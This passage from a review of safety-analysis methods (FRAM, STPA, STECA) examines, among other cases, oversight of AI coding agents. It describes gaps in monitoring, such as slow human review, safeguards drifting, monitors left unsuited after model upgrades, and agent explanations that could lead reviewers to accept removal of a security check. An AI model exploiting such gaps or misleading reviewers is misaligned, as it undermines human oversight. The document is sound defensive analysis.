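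Alongside STPA and FRAM, the researchers used System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a method related to STPA for systems that exist only as a description of how people intend to run them. Analysts search the description for missing controllers, missing feedback and poor coordination. AI companies publish no single document of this kind, so the researchers wrote one from public sources. They found that the sources identify someone who can authorise temporary use of a model before a full audit, but nobody with the matching power to pause or restrict it. The sources also describe controls such as command restrictions and sandboxes (closed environments that limit what an agent can do) without identifying who maintains the policies behind them. The companies may have people in these roles, but outsiders cannot verify this from the public sources.

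The STPA analysis had three controllers, which were the safety and security team, the software engineer and the AI agent. Its most useful findings concern cases in which every safeguard could work as designed and still be too slow. The safety team may recognise that it should shut down an agent, but have to wait for approval. The warning may be stuck in a queue, or automated systems may already have passed on the harmful code by the time the shutdown command arrives. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that people reviewed flagged activity about 30 minutes after an interaction ended. An agent that took one action every ten seconds could take another 180 actions in that time.

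The FRAM model has six functions, of which the last two are background functions:

- **Develop software using an agent.** A developer writes the task, approves some of the agent's actions and submits the resulting code for review.
- **Generate and execute code changes.** The agent writes code, runs commands and explains what it has done.
- **Integrate changes.** Automated tests, an AI reviewer and a human reviewer check the code before it enters the codebase, the company's shared body of code.
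- **Monitor agents.** AI monitors and human analysts examine sessions after they end.
- **Provide infrastructure.** Platform engineers supply computing power, access to files and networks, and logging systems.
- **Set policies and permissions.** Managers and safety staff set the agent's standing instructions, the review rules and the thresholds for alerts.

The last function controls all four foreground functions, so a policy change can affect the developer, the agent, the reviewer and the monitor together. To find possible problems, the researchers asked what would happen if several functions produced barely acceptable results at the same time. They describe four patterns that could weaken the safeguards even when nothing has failed.

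### Four ways that ordinary use could weaken safeguards

In the first pattern, correlated drift, people gradually relax several safeguards for similar reasons. Staff grant exceptions to an agent's permissions so that it can finish useful work. Analysts remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. The review rules stay the same while the amount of code grows, so each change gets less attention. Each decision seems reasonable to the person making it, but they all weaken the safeguards.

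Suppose a harmful change has to get past three independent safeguards, each of which misses one in ten. About one harmful change in 1,000 will get through. If one safeguard deteriorates and misses two in ten, the number doubles to two in 1,000. If all three deteriorate by that amount, it rises to eight in 1,000, even though the manager of each safeguard would see its miss rate only double.

This pattern develops over weeks and months, so Carlucci and colleagues had to move policy setting from the background to the foreground to describe it.

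A model upgrade causes a sudden rather than gradual mismatch between the model and its monitoring, because the monitor's thresholds and analysts' ideas of what looks suspicious still fit the old model. The risk is greatest if staff get the new model before the company has finished testing it or updating the monitors. Even a better model could cause this problem, since the monitor may not be set up for its new ways of working.

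The third pattern develops through a feedback loop. The agent writes code, tests and documentation, and once reviewers have accepted them, they become part of what it reads before its next task. Suppose an agent often omits the check on who is allowed to open a file and writes tests that don't cover it. After some months, many source files may lack the check and still pass their tests, so a reviewer who compares new code with the existing codebase would find nothing unusual. Human programmers can spread bad habits in the same way, but an agent that contributes to many projects could spread them faster.

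In the last pattern, the reviewer receives the agent's code along with its explanation and may read the explanation first. If the agent describes a security check as redundant, the reviewer may look for evidence that it is redundant instead of asking what it was for. The researchers argue that this could affect even a careful reviewer with plenty of time. Adding reviewers might therefore not help if they all read the same explanation first.

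These patterns are plausible, but some are better examples of functional resonance than others. Correlated drift fits well because several small changes combine to produce a large effect. The influence of the explanation is mostly a problem with one coupling, between the agent's output and the reviewer's judgement, so an analyst could describe it without a theory of resonance.

### Whether STPA could have found the same patterns

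Carlucci and colleagues argue that STPA reveals gaps in a designed control structure, while FRAM reveals how a well-designed structure can degrade through ordinary use. Their own results make this distinction less clear. The hazards and loss scenarios in the STPA appendix overlap with much of what the FRAM analysis found, and the STECA analysis also identified the risk that policies could drift if nobody maintained them.

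The table compares the patterns with these findings. The last column lists measurements the researchers propose and other checks a company could make.

| FRAM pattern | Closest finding from STPA or STECA | How a company could check for it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated drift | Nobody is named as responsible for maintaining policies; repeated harmless alerts make people less responsive | Count permission exceptions and their age; compare the amount of agent-written code with reviewers' capacity |
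| Mismatch after an upgrade | Safeguards do not match the model's capabilities | Test the monitor on the new model before staff use it |
| Codebase reflects the agent's judgements | The system under evaluation influences the evaluation criteria | Have people write tests for some features without seeing the agent's tests |
| Review anchored by the explanation | AI output enters the codebase without effective independent verification | Plant faults, and compare reviewers who read the explanation first with those who read the code first |

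STPA could probably have produced all four patterns if its analysts had added the people who set policies and the people who review code as separate controllers. The published control structure includes neither group, and its seven control actions do not include accepting a change. With these additions, "the reviewer accepts a harmful change" would be an obvious unsafe control action, and the agent's explanation would be part of the feedback the reviewer relies on. "The safety team removes a monitoring rule while other safeguards are weakening" would lead to correlated drift.

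FRAM did make the common source of the drift easier to see, since one function controlled the other four. The researchers used STECA and STPA to identify which controls and lines of responsibility a company should disclose, and used FRAM to identify measurements that would show whether the controls still worked months later. They suggest publishing summaries of these measurements and giving the details to an auditor in confidence, because a list of exceptions or gaps in monitoring could help an attacker.

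The comparison cannot show which method is better at finding such problems. The same team did both analyses in parallel and based its FRAM functions on the STPA control structure, so ideas from one analysis could easily have influenced the other.

### How far to trust the patterns

The biggest weakness is the lack of observation. Carlucci and colleagues worked only from public documents, and they acknowledge that their FRAM model therefore describes work-as-imagined. The documents do include a few facts about real practice, such as Anthropic's statement that developers often approve some code changes and simple commands automatically. This supports the idea that approvals can become routine, but it does not show that developers approve less carefully over time or that reviewers and monitors are drifting too.

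A language model also helped the researchers identify couplings between the FRAM functions and suggested possible patterns. For the STPA, a model generated about 250 loss scenarios, which the researchers checked, and a separate instance grouped them into more general types. The researchers warn that this help may have skewed which possibilities they considered. A language model might readily suggest familiar ideas, such as drift and over-trust in automation, for almost any company.

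The researchers discarded two other patterns. In one, an agent leaked information through the side effects of its work, which they judged unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed. In the other, the control software gradually decayed, which turned out to be an ordinary software quality problem. Reporting these rejected ideas makes the study more credible, but the researchers chose between the patterns by reasoning, without data that could have shown their choices to be wrong.

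All four patterns can occur without an agent deliberately evading its monitors, and such evasion would be outside FRAM's usual scope. A company that found no sign of them would therefore have evidence about its everyday practices, but little evidence that its safeguards could stop an agent working against them.

### Checking a forecast against what happened

No published study appears to have compared a FRAM forecast about AI or automation with what later happened. Ferreira and Cañas chose dates that are still in the future. The code-review model is an illustration and does not describe a particular team. Carlucci and colleagues say they have not confirmed their patterns in practice, and that only the companies have the data to do so.

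Two older forecasts offered better opportunities for testing. Macchi and colleagues predicted that an early clearance and a wrongly configured alert could delay a controller's monitoring, but they tested this only in a simulation on paper. Hollnagel predicted that planning might vary a great deal after the nuclear merger. Researchers could have compared the number of late or revised plans before and after the merger, but the Swedish regulator wrote in the foreword to his report that it saw no need for further research at the time.

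A fair test would need more precise predictions. The prediction that "safeguards may drift" is hard to disprove, because some safeguard will probably weaken at any large company. A prediction that the average reviewer will miss at least twice as many planted faults within six months could be disproved. The analyst should also list the couplings they expect to stay the same, and someone should later count the important changes the forecast missed. Otherwise, an analyst could appear successful by predicting dozens of problems and highlighting the few that occurred.

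Useful forecasts are also hard to check, because people act on them. If a company updates its monitor before a model upgrade, the predicted mismatch may never occur, and the company won't know whether the forecast was wrong or the precaution worked. It could learn more by introducing a precaution in some departments before others. For example, half of its software teams could hide the agent's explanation until reviewers had recorded their own opinion of the code, while the rest continued as before. If both groups found the same share of planted faults, the forecast about explanations would look doubtful, at least for that company and that version of the agent.

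## Controlled experiments on people and AI working together

Researchers have run experiments on other tasks in which people judge the same cases with and without AI advice. The results bear on FRAM's idea that a function may damp or amplify the variability it receives. When people use AI, the tool may damp variability by reducing the differences between people's judgements, and people may damp it by correcting the tool's mistakes. None of the experiments below tested a FRAM model, so applying their results to FRAM takes some interpretation.

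### Joint activity testing

Developers often test an AI program by itself. Since 2020, a laboratory at Ohio State University has tested people and machines together, using a method called joint activity testing. In *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, Morey and Rayo describe measuring how well a person and a machine perform together as their task gets harder, which should help testers anticipate cases they did not try. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024) traces the approach back to Woods's 1985 article on joint cognitive systems and calls the laboratory's work promising but not yet definitive. The claim that the method helps testers anticipate untried cases is the hardest to establish, because a new kind of failure may not fit on their scale of difficulty.

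In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), Morey, Rayo and Woods describe asking 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to review ten past intensive care cases and rate their concern about each patient. Everyone saw vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, AI annotations highlighting relevant data, both, or neither. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the team built these tools to represent ones already in use in health care. The AI was an early-warning algorithm that produced a percentage, so the results are only indirect evidence about chatbots.

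Good performance meant high concern for emergency patients and low concern for the others. Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages express the change in concern as a share of the gap between participants' average ratings of emergency and non-emergency patients without AI. For example, if they rated emergency patients 7 on average and other patients 4 without AI, a change of 100% for the worse would lower an emergency patient's rating by three points, from 7 to the non-emergency average of 4.

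Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect, and adding them to the predictions made no significant difference. Participants tended to follow the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, even when the highlighted data did not support it.

The theory of joint cognitive systems explains why a test should include bad predictions. In slides for a Norwegian seminar, Woods (2025) points out that a machine may act appropriately for its own model of the world when the actual world is different. Control then depends on whether a person notices. Separate tests can measure how often an algorithm is wrong and how well nurses judge patients unaided, but not how nurses respond to a wrong prediction. Here, the algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses found easy, so an evaluator who tested them separately might have expected the nurses to make up for its weaknesses. But when the nurses saw the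 misleading predictions, they got those cases wrong too.

Average accuracy can hide this problem. For example, if a tool is very accurate for nine patients in ten and very misleading for the tenth, the midpoints of the two ranges give an average improvement of about 43% (0.9 × 60% − 0.1 × 108%). But if the tenth patient is an emergency, nurses will rate them as less urgent than a typical stable patient. The average would stay positive until the tool misled nurses about more than a third of their patients.

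The experiment also exposes a gap in Hollnagel's damping rules, under which people lose time interpreting or checking an imprecise output. A wrong percentage looks like a right one, and participants did not reliably recognise which predictions were wrong. A FRAM analyst should therefore ask whether the person receiving an output can tell that it is imprecise.

### Where AI made judgements more consistent

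*AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues, 2026) found that AI greatly reduced differences between physicians. Thirteen American physicians looked for eight kinds of abnormality in 750 images, once without AI and once with it, at least 28 days apart. The tool, Sonio Suspect, is a commercial deep-learning image classifier, not a language model, and at least one of the researchers is affiliated with its maker.

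With AI, the physicians' agreement rose from 0.26 to 0.72, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They detected 88.5% of abnormalities, up from 54.2%, raised fewer false alarms overall, and took 23 seconds per image, down from 40. All thirteen detected more abnormalities with AI, although three raised slightly more false alarms.

The tool was wrong in 12% of cases. Physicians followed it in 70% of the cases where it missed an abnormality and in 76% of its false alarms, so they damped some of its errors but passed on most of them. The tool may have misled them, or these images may have been hard for everyone. Comparing these results with the physicians' unaided readings of the same images would help distinguish the two explanations.

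Greater agreement also makes a second opinion less useful. If two unaided physicians each detected 54.2% of abnormalities and their misses were independent, together they would detect about 79%. A single physician using the AI detected more than that. But a second physician using the same AI would add less than an independent one, because both physicians would tend to miss what the AI missed.

Some smaller studies of X-rays found similar results. In *From routine full-spine radiographs to decision-oriented Risser stratification*, three surgeons used a deep-learning tool to judge skeletal maturity. Their accuracy ranged from 72% to 86% without AI and from 86% to 88% with it. Each surgeon's reading times also varied less, so the AI damped variation in both precision and timing. However, each surgeon read only 50 cases, so the accuracy gap between the best and worst shrank from just seven cases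 to one. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, agreement among five clinicians rose from 0.49 to 0.61 with AI, and the less experienced ones improved most.

AI does not always have this effect. *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* reports that the consistency of each radiologist's scores was about the same with and without AI.

People can also gain consistency from a tool without accepting all its mistakes. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* examined X-rays of children with a condition that makes bones brittle. Agreement between radiologists rose from 0.52 to 0.74 with AI. At least five radiologists contradicted the tool in 86 instances, and they were right in 76. The count excludes any mistakes most of the radiologists accepted, so it does not show what share of the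 tool's errors they caught.

### When the AI is wrong

The same problem arises when people use language models to help supervise other AI systems. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) used tasks such as judging whether an agent's plan was unsafe. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 questions, and took the most common of three raters' answers to each question. In one form of assistance, an Anthropic Sonnet model offered up to three answers with reasons. In the other, a Google Gemini model divided the task into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about.

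Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 62.5% without AI, 61.7% with Sonnet and 64.5% with Gemini. The differences are larger when the questions are divided by whether the model answered them correctly on its own. The table combines Shi and colleagues' figures to show people's accuracy on each group.

| | Model was right | Model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet: people without assistance | 76% | 37% |
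| Sonnet: people with assistance | 84% | 21% |
| Gemini: people without assistance | 78% | 36% |
| Gemini: people with assistance | 89% | 22% |

A model working alone scores, by definition, 100% in one column and 0% in the other. The gap between the columns is about 40 points for unaided people and more than 60 for assisted people, so assisted people were more consistent than the model but less consistent than unaided people. This loss of consistency affected safety directly, since unaided raters recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% for raters assisted by Sonnet and 84.9% for those assisted by Gemini.

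Offering alternatives did not solve the problem. In a test of detecting deception, Sonnet's answers were listed in random order, so the order did not reveal which one the model preferred. When the preferred answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time.

Shi and colleagues do not claim to have proven that the assistance caused the differences between conditions. On two factual tests, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when assisting, so the advice raters saw may have differed from the answers used to sort the questions. The differences also varied widely by task. With Sonnet's help, accuracy was over 30 points higher on a test about bias and 26 points lower on one about facts.

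It is important to compare people's answers with their unaided answers to the same questions, because both people and AI can get hard questions wrong. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed five earlier experiments with 1,074 participants. In an art task, misleading advice lowered accuracy from 51% to 34%. Among people with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology, it lowered accuracy from 51% to 44%. In a trip-planning task, accuracy barely changed, from 47% before participants saw the misleading advice to 46% afterwards, so the 46% figure alone would have exaggerated the harm.

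In the art results, participants who did better when the AI's advice was misleading tended to do worse when it was right, so telling people to distrust the tool in general could mean losing much of its benefit.

One possible reason people follow bad advice is that they count the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows that a weak AI can make people's decisions worse when they treat its opinion as new evidence, although it rests partly on information they already have. Suppose a loose sensor shows a normal heart rate for a patient in danger. A nurse sees the reading, then takes an AI prediction based on it as confirmation. One faulty output has reached the nurse through two couplings and had a larger effect than it would have had through one. This is amplification in FRAM's sense, and a diagram that included the sensor would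 show both routes.

### Learning what to expect from a tool

Hollnagel argues that people compensate for each other's variability once they know what to expect. One of the experiments that Liu reanalysed tested how people respond when an AI's quality suddenly changes. Participants made 30 chess decisions with advice, and for one group the quality of the advice fell from 80% to 20% after the twentieth decision. That group chose good moves 70% of the time in the ten decisions before the change, 21% in the next five and 33% in the last five. Their initial choices, made before they saw the advice, did not show the same drop, so harder positions do not explain the drop in their final choices.

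Of the 48 participants whose earlier scores were high enough for the comparison, only four returned to at least 90% of their previous level. Ten decisions may have been too few for the rest to adapt. The change was also extreme, though a model update could cause a smaller one.

People may adjust too little even after seeing a tool's error rate. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five were set up to fail. They then bid to use the tool on tasks that paid 50 cents for a successful diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one error and 21 cents after five.

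If success depended only on the tool, and people expected it to fail as often as it did in the demonstration, the chance would be worth 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. The bids fell by six cents instead of twenty. Some of this caution was reasonable, because ten attempts are a small sample and participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves.

More accurate self-assessment may not help either. In another experiment Liu reanalysed, a tutorial helped people judge their own performance more accurately but did not noticeably improve their answers when the AI was wrong.

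In a randomised experiment with 354 participants, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that people who had received AI help with fraction problems later did worse and gave up more readily without it. Participants' pay did not depend on correct answers, so the effect might be smaller where people have more reason to try. But if the effect carries over to other work, people who rely on an AI tool may be less able to correct its errors.

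### Differences from everyday work

These experiments mostly tested individual judgements, but a nurse on a ward can examine the patient again or ask a colleague who has seen a similar case. Either could reduce the effect of a bad prediction. A colleague who has seen the same prediction may be less help, since they could make the same mistake as the nurse.

The stakes were also low, since the nursing students took part through a course activity and their ratings could not harm a patient. Real danger might make nurses check more carefully, but it might also make them reluctant to ignore a warning if they could have to justify that later.

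Months of use could help nurses recognise patterns in a tool's output, or lead them to check it less. Many experiments also include far more errors than a good tool would make. In the art and dermatology tasks, the advice was misleading in five of 24 judgements. People may be less alert to an error that occurs once in a thousand cases. A hospital should therefore not assume that an effect will be the same size on its wards as in an experiment.

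An STPA team could have anticipated the nurses' mistake in general terms. "The nurse does not call for help for a deteriorating patient" is an unsafe control action, and a misleading prediction that distorts the nurse's process model is an obvious cause. A FRAM team could have found the same danger by supposing that the prediction was imprecise. Neither analysis would have shown how far nurses' judgements would swing, or that highlighting contrary data would help so little.

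Experiments could also test possible remedies. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) offers fourteen design guidelines based on a review of 120 articles and feedback from practitioners. One is to make technology no more assertive than necessary, which might mean replacing the red bar with something less dominant. The practitioners' feedback helped make the guidelines clearer and more practical, but it does not show that following them prevents mistakes.

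Researchers could test FRAM itself by asking two groups of analysts to predict which of several displays would best help nurses correct the AI's errors. Both groups would have the same information, but only one would have a FRAM model. If both predicted the results equally well, the model would not have improved the forecasts.

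## Numerical and simulated versions of FRAM

Experiments can measure how far a wrong prediction shifts a nurse's judgement, but an ordinary FRAM diagram cannot record the result. The lines between its hexagons show that one function depends on another, but not how strongly. This matters little for the X-ray department, which has six couplings among its foreground functions. Grabbe's overtaking model has 799, so analysts need a way to decide which to examine first. Engineers also want numbers when they have to compare two designs or estimate how often something will go wrong. Patriarca (2017), an engineer at Sapienza University of Rome, told a meeting of FRAM users that he wanted a reliable and reproducible method.

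To get numbers from a FRAM diagram, analysts have to add a scale for outputs, a probability for each point on the scale, and a rule for how much variation passes through a coupling. They also have to decide how working conditions change all of these. Most of the numbers in the studies below came from experts or from the researchers themselves.

### Scoring couplings

The best-known scoring method comes from Patriarca, Di Gravio and Costantino (2017), in *A Monte Carlo evolution of the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM)*. They give each coupling a score:

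Score = *T* × *P* × *a* × *b* × *e*

- *T* is the timing of the upstream output: 1 for on time, 2 for too early, 3 for too late and 4 for not at all.
- *P* is its precision: 1 for precise, 2 for acceptable, 3 for imprecise and 4 for wrong.
- *a* and *b* describe how the downstream function responds to the timing and the precision. Each is 2 if the coupling amplifies variability, 1 if it has no effect and 0.5 if it damps variability.
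- *e* represents the scenario. Analysts rate how severe each working condition is (1, 2 or 4), multiply by how much it affects the upstream function (0, 0.5 or 1), and take the average. If the average is below 1, they use 1.

The ranked worklist in the X-ray department is an invented example. On the bad afternoon it reached the radiologist on time (1) but was imprecise (3). If the scenario factor is 1 and reading neither damps nor amplifies the problem, the coupling scores 1 × 3 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 3. With two radiologists, an unflagged image waits only forty minutes, so analysts might decide that reading damps the imprecision, which lowers the score to 1 × 3 × 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. With one radiologist, they might decide that reading amplifies the imprecision, which raises the score to 6.

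Outputs vary from day to day, so Patriarca and colleagues replace the fixed timing and precision scores with probabilities. For example, an output that the experts expected to be on time has a 70% chance of scoring 1, 15% of scoring 2, 10% of scoring 3 and 5% of scoring 4. A Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly draws random scores using these probabilities and records how often the coupling's score is high.

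Patriarca and colleagues applied this to runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it should not be. Their model had 24 functions, and three experts supplied the values. They set the limit at 24, the score of an output that is late (3) and only acceptable (2), with one amplifying factor (2), in a moderately difficult scenario (2). They counted a coupling as critical if more than 5% of 1,000 samples exceeded the limit.

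Communication between pilots and controllers was especially important. Its coupling to the function in which an aircraft starts to cross a runway exceeded the limit in none of the samples in the easiest of six scenarios, 27.5% in the next four, and 77% in the hardest. Patriarca and colleagues recommended checking whether staff use standard phrases and full call signs in everyday work. The advice is sensible, but an experienced controller could probably have given it without a simulation. *FRAM to assess performance variability in everyday work* (Patriarca, Di Gravio and colleagues, 2017) applied the same approach to a railway, again using experts' judgements.

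The four identical results of 27.5% are partly due to the scale. Multiplying two scores from 1 to 4 gives only nine different values, so the result stays the same as conditions worsen and then jumps when one of those values crosses the limit. A safety manager who saw 27.5% in four scenarios might wrongly conclude that they were equally dangerous.

The simulation also treats each coupling separately. A high score on one coupling does not change the timing or precision of the next function's output. Patriarca and colleagues join critical couplings into "critical paths" only after the scoring. The method therefore identifies where variability might accumulate but does not simulate the accumulation.

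### False precision and linear logic

A common objection to such scores is that they look like measurements but are only rankings. An expert may be confident that a late output is worse than an early one, but has no basis for calling it exactly one and a half times as bad. The choice of numbers can change which output ranks as worse. An output that is late but precise scores 3, and one that is early but only acceptable, meaning that it needs some adjustment, scores 4. If the analysts had given lateness 5 points, the late output would have ranked as worse. The scale also gives 4 points to an output that is classed as precise but never arrives, the same score as the early, acceptable one.

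Random sampling does not remove this uncertainty. Suppose the invented worklist is always on time, and is precise on 80% of days, acceptable on 15% and imprecise on 5%. With one radiologist and an amplifying factor of 2, its scores are 2, 4 and 6 respectively. If the limit is 5, about 5% of samples will exceed it, because the analysts entered 5% as the probability of an imprecise worklist. Running a million samples instead of 1,000 would tend to bring the result closer to 5%, but would not test whether the analysts' guess was right.

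Multiplication also brings back some of the reasoning that FRAM was meant to replace, because it gives each influence a fixed proportional effect, whatever else is happening. In the X-ray department, losing one radiologist multiplied the wait for an unflagged image by five but would barely have delayed a flagged one, so no single amplifying factor fits both cases. The analysts could choose a different factor for each, but they would first have to work out the dangerous combination that the simulation was supposed to reveal.

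Patriarca and colleagues can reply that they intend the scores to guide an investigation and help people choose what to monitor. They do not present them as accident probabilities, and they say that real data could help validate the method. Scoring also helps analysts notice when they disagree, because two who both write "amplifies" may have very different effects in mind and will discover this when they have to choose a number. Because each coupling has its own score, good inputs cannot hide a bad one, as they could when Macchi took a median.

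This reply is convincing when a team uses the scores to decide where to look first. Even then, the team should repeat the calculation with other reasonable scales and trust the ranking only for couplings that stay near the top. It does not justify calling a system safe just because its scores fall below 24.

### Fuzzy logic for working conditions

Hirose, whose simulation of the Cali crash appeared among the aviation cases, scores working conditions instead of outputs. He adapted the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM), which Hollnagel published in 1998 and later called obsolete. Hirose still considers it useful for representing how people trade thoroughness for efficiency.

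Each function has eleven working conditions, such as available time and quality of communication, scored from 0 to 100. In fuzzy logic, a score can belong partly to two categories, so a score of 75 for working conditions might be half "compatible" and half "advantageous". Hirose weights the conditions by their importance to the function and uses rules to translate them into four "control modes", from strategic, in which people can plan ahead, to scrambled, in which they are close to panic. He then converts the mixture of modes into a probability that the function will fail.

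In his original model, a change in one function's probability alters the conditions of the functions that depend on it:

New condition score = old score × (old failure probability ÷ new failure probability)

If an upstream function becomes twice as likely to fail, the affected conditions downstream lose half their points. This helps explain why most of the later problems in the Cali simulation had almost no effect. The misunderstandings with air traffic control had already raised that function's failure probability by a factor of roughly 1,500, enough to cut an affected condition from 100 points to less than 0.1, so later problems could not lower it much further.

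*Development of FRAM Model Based on Structure of Complex Adaptive Systems* (Hirose and Sawaragi, 2019) presented a later version in which working conditions and functions repeatedly affect each other. In his thesis, Hirose used this version to study a self-driving car that may ask the driver to take over in an emergency. The nine-function model began with a distracted driver and every working condition at 100, and then available time dropped to zero.

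Hirose compared three kinds of alert. The first prompted the driver to look at the road and the car's display, the second explained what was wrong, and the third told the driver what to do. All three led to recovery when the alert came at step 1 of the simulation and the driver acted at step 5. When the alert came at step 6 and the driver acted at step 15, only the first did. Hirose concluded that drivers need to stay aware of the traffic even while the car is driving itself.

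The conclusion is plausible, but the model's design biased the results towards it. The prompt to look around switched on two functions, watching the traffic and watching the display. The other alerts left both switched off, so the simulated drivers who received them acted without looking at anything. A fairer comparison would let every driver look at the road and vary only the content of the alert.

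The timing results are also hard to apply. When the prompt to look around came at step 6, a driver who acted at step 9 took until about step 80 to recover, much longer than one who waited until step 15. Few safety engineers would advise drivers to wait because of this result. The steps also do not correspond to seconds, so a carmaker cannot use the model to decide how much warning to give.

Hirose acknowledges how many choices are involved. Eleven conditions for each of nine functions require 99 weights, which he obtained by comparing the conditions' importance in pairs. For Cali he had set the weights more directly, giving 100 to the most important conditions and judging the rest against them. He suggests machine learning could eventually derive such weights from real data.

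### Searching every combination

A model checker searches a model's possible states for any that break a stated requirement. *Extended FRAM by Integrating with Model Checking to Effectively Explore Hazard Evolution* (Duan, Tian and Wu, 2015) gives rules for how the variability of different functions interacts, so that a model checker can search for paths to a hazard. Yang, Tian and a colleague then applied an existing checker, SPIN, to a version of the German altitude warning. According to Hirose, they wanted to illustrate functional resonance.

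Such a search can find a failure that nobody has imagined, as the invented X-ray example shows. The patient is upright or lying down, the threshold is 70 or 75, and the department has two radiologists or has had only one since noon, which makes eight combinations. Given the department's rules and the requirement that someone read every urgent image within an hour, a checker would try all eight and report the only one that fails, which is a patient lying down, a threshold of 75 and one radiologist.

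This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody can tell which combinations a FRAM analyst considered. The full example has 100,000 combinations, which is few for a computer. But the aircraft collision-avoidance system that Leveson's team specified has at least 10^40 states, so an analyst would have to simplify it drastically before using this method.

A complete search can still give false reassurance if the model doesn't match the hospital. If the analysts had assumed that two radiologists were always present, the checker would have tried only four combinations and found nothing wrong, although the problem would still have existed in the hospital. The search also does not depend on FRAM's hexagons, since an STPA team that had identified the same three conditions could give them to the same program.

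*Conceptualization of a functional random walker for the analysis of socio-technical systems* (Patriarca and Simone, 2024) proposes a simulated walker that moves at random between functions, for use in models too large to search completely. The walker is adapted from network theory to account for the variability transferred along the way. It makes a large model easier to study, but is more likely than a full search to miss a rare and dangerous combination.

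### Models that carry data

Analysts can avoid abstract scores by giving each function real quantities and an equation. Hill and Slater added this capability to the FRAM Model Visualiser through what they call metadata. Each item has a name and a value, such as "power" and "1,000 watts". A coupling passes the values to the next function, which can use them in its own calculation.

They demonstrate it with a kettle. One background function supplies 1,000 grams of water at 20 °C, another supplies 1,000 watts, and a third sets the heating time to 300 seconds. The function "to boil water" combines these with the amount of energy needed to warm water, 4.184 joules per gram for each degree:

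20 + (1,000 × 300) ÷ (1,000 × 4.184) = 91.7 °C

The result passes to the function that pours the water onto the tea leaves, where another equation could estimate the quality of the tea. An ordinary FRAM analysis would show only that the water might be too cool. But an equation can be wrong outside the conditions it was written for. If the heating time were 400 seconds, the temperature equation would give about 116 °C, and the analyst would have to add a rule that water in an open kettle stops heating at 100 °C. Hill and Slater chose the inputs themselves and set the physics aside because they wanted to show how the software works.

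The software runs a model in cycles. By default, a function waits until all its aspects are available, but the analyst can let it proceed with any one of them, or hold it until some condition is met. The model can therefore represent staff who start work even though a document is missing. The software also finds functions that would wait for each other forever, an error that is easy to overlook in a large diagram. Cycles show only the order of events, so an analyst who needs durations in minutes or hours has to include time as one of the quantities.

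In the X-ray department, the couplings could carry the patient's position, the program's score, the threshold, the number of images waiting and the number of radiologists. The model would then calculate a wait in minutes rather than a score such as 6, so a manager could compare it with the one-hour limit when deciding whether to call a radiologist back.

An analyst could also run the simulation repeatedly with different patients and staffing to estimate how often the dangerous combination occurs. Neither an ordinary FRAM analysis nor STPA provides this estimate. Suppose that 20% of patients with a collapsed lung cannot sit up, the threshold is 75 on half of all days, and only one radiologist is working on 10% of afternoons. If these conditions are independent, all three will coincide for 1% of collapsed-lung patients who arrive in the afternoon. Winter illness might make them coincide more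 often by bringing in weaker patients and keeping radiologists at home. The analyst could represent this by coupling both functions to the season, but would need hospital records to know how strong the effect is.

Functional signatures, which record when each function was active and what it produced, would also help analysts compare different runs of the same work. *A dynamic version of the FRAM for capturing variability in complex operations (2021)* addresses the same need and criticises existing FRAM tools because they cannot capture how variability changes over time.

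### Using measurements instead of judgements

Damping is one of the hardest things for an expert to estimate, but it can be inferred from operational data. Bellini, Ceravolo and Nesi (2017), whose study of urban transport introduced the idea of damping capacity, calculate it from delays. For each run of the work, they measure how far a function's delay was from its usual value and divide the difference by the function's normal margin of variation. They select the runs in which the upstream function deviated by at least one margin, and calculate what share of its deviation disappeared downstream. A result of 100% means complete damping, and a negative result means amplification.

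Bellini and colleagues give an example with ten delays in managing finances and the matching delays in two functions that depend on it. They report that coordinating emergency action damped 81% of the deviation, while coordinating services amplified it, with a result of −345%. Their equations and figures give 86% and −441%. They seem to have left two runs that fell exactly on the margin out of one sum but included them in another. The error does not change which function damps the deviation and which amplifies it.

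The choice of margin matters more. Bellini and colleagues also tried fixed margins of 24 hours for finance and one hour for the other functions, with no delay as the expected value. With these settings, the same equations give only 29% damping by emergency coordination. Most of the apparent amplification in services comes from a single run with a financial delay of 168 hours and a service delay of 96 hours. The delay became shorter, but 96 hours was far more unusual for service coordination, which was usually only two hours late, than 168 hours was for finance. A manager who cares about total waiting time might reasonably call this damping.

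Even real delays would not prove that one function had made the other late, since a flood or a strike could delay both. Still, anyone with the data can repeat Bellini and colleagues' calculation and find mistakes in it, which is an advantage over scoring methods. Bellini and colleagues also criticise an earlier version of FRAM, which Slater built as a Bayesian network (a diagram of linked probabilities), for assuming that all upstream variation reaches the next function. That fault is specific to Slater's model, since a Bayesian network can include damping if the analyst gives a function some chance of finishing on time after a late input.

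Repeated tests of AI agents are another source of measurements. An executable version of the FRAM model by Carlucci and colleagues could use these tests of the agent's behaviour and company records of the reviewers' workload to calculate when code would start to arrive faster than people could check it.

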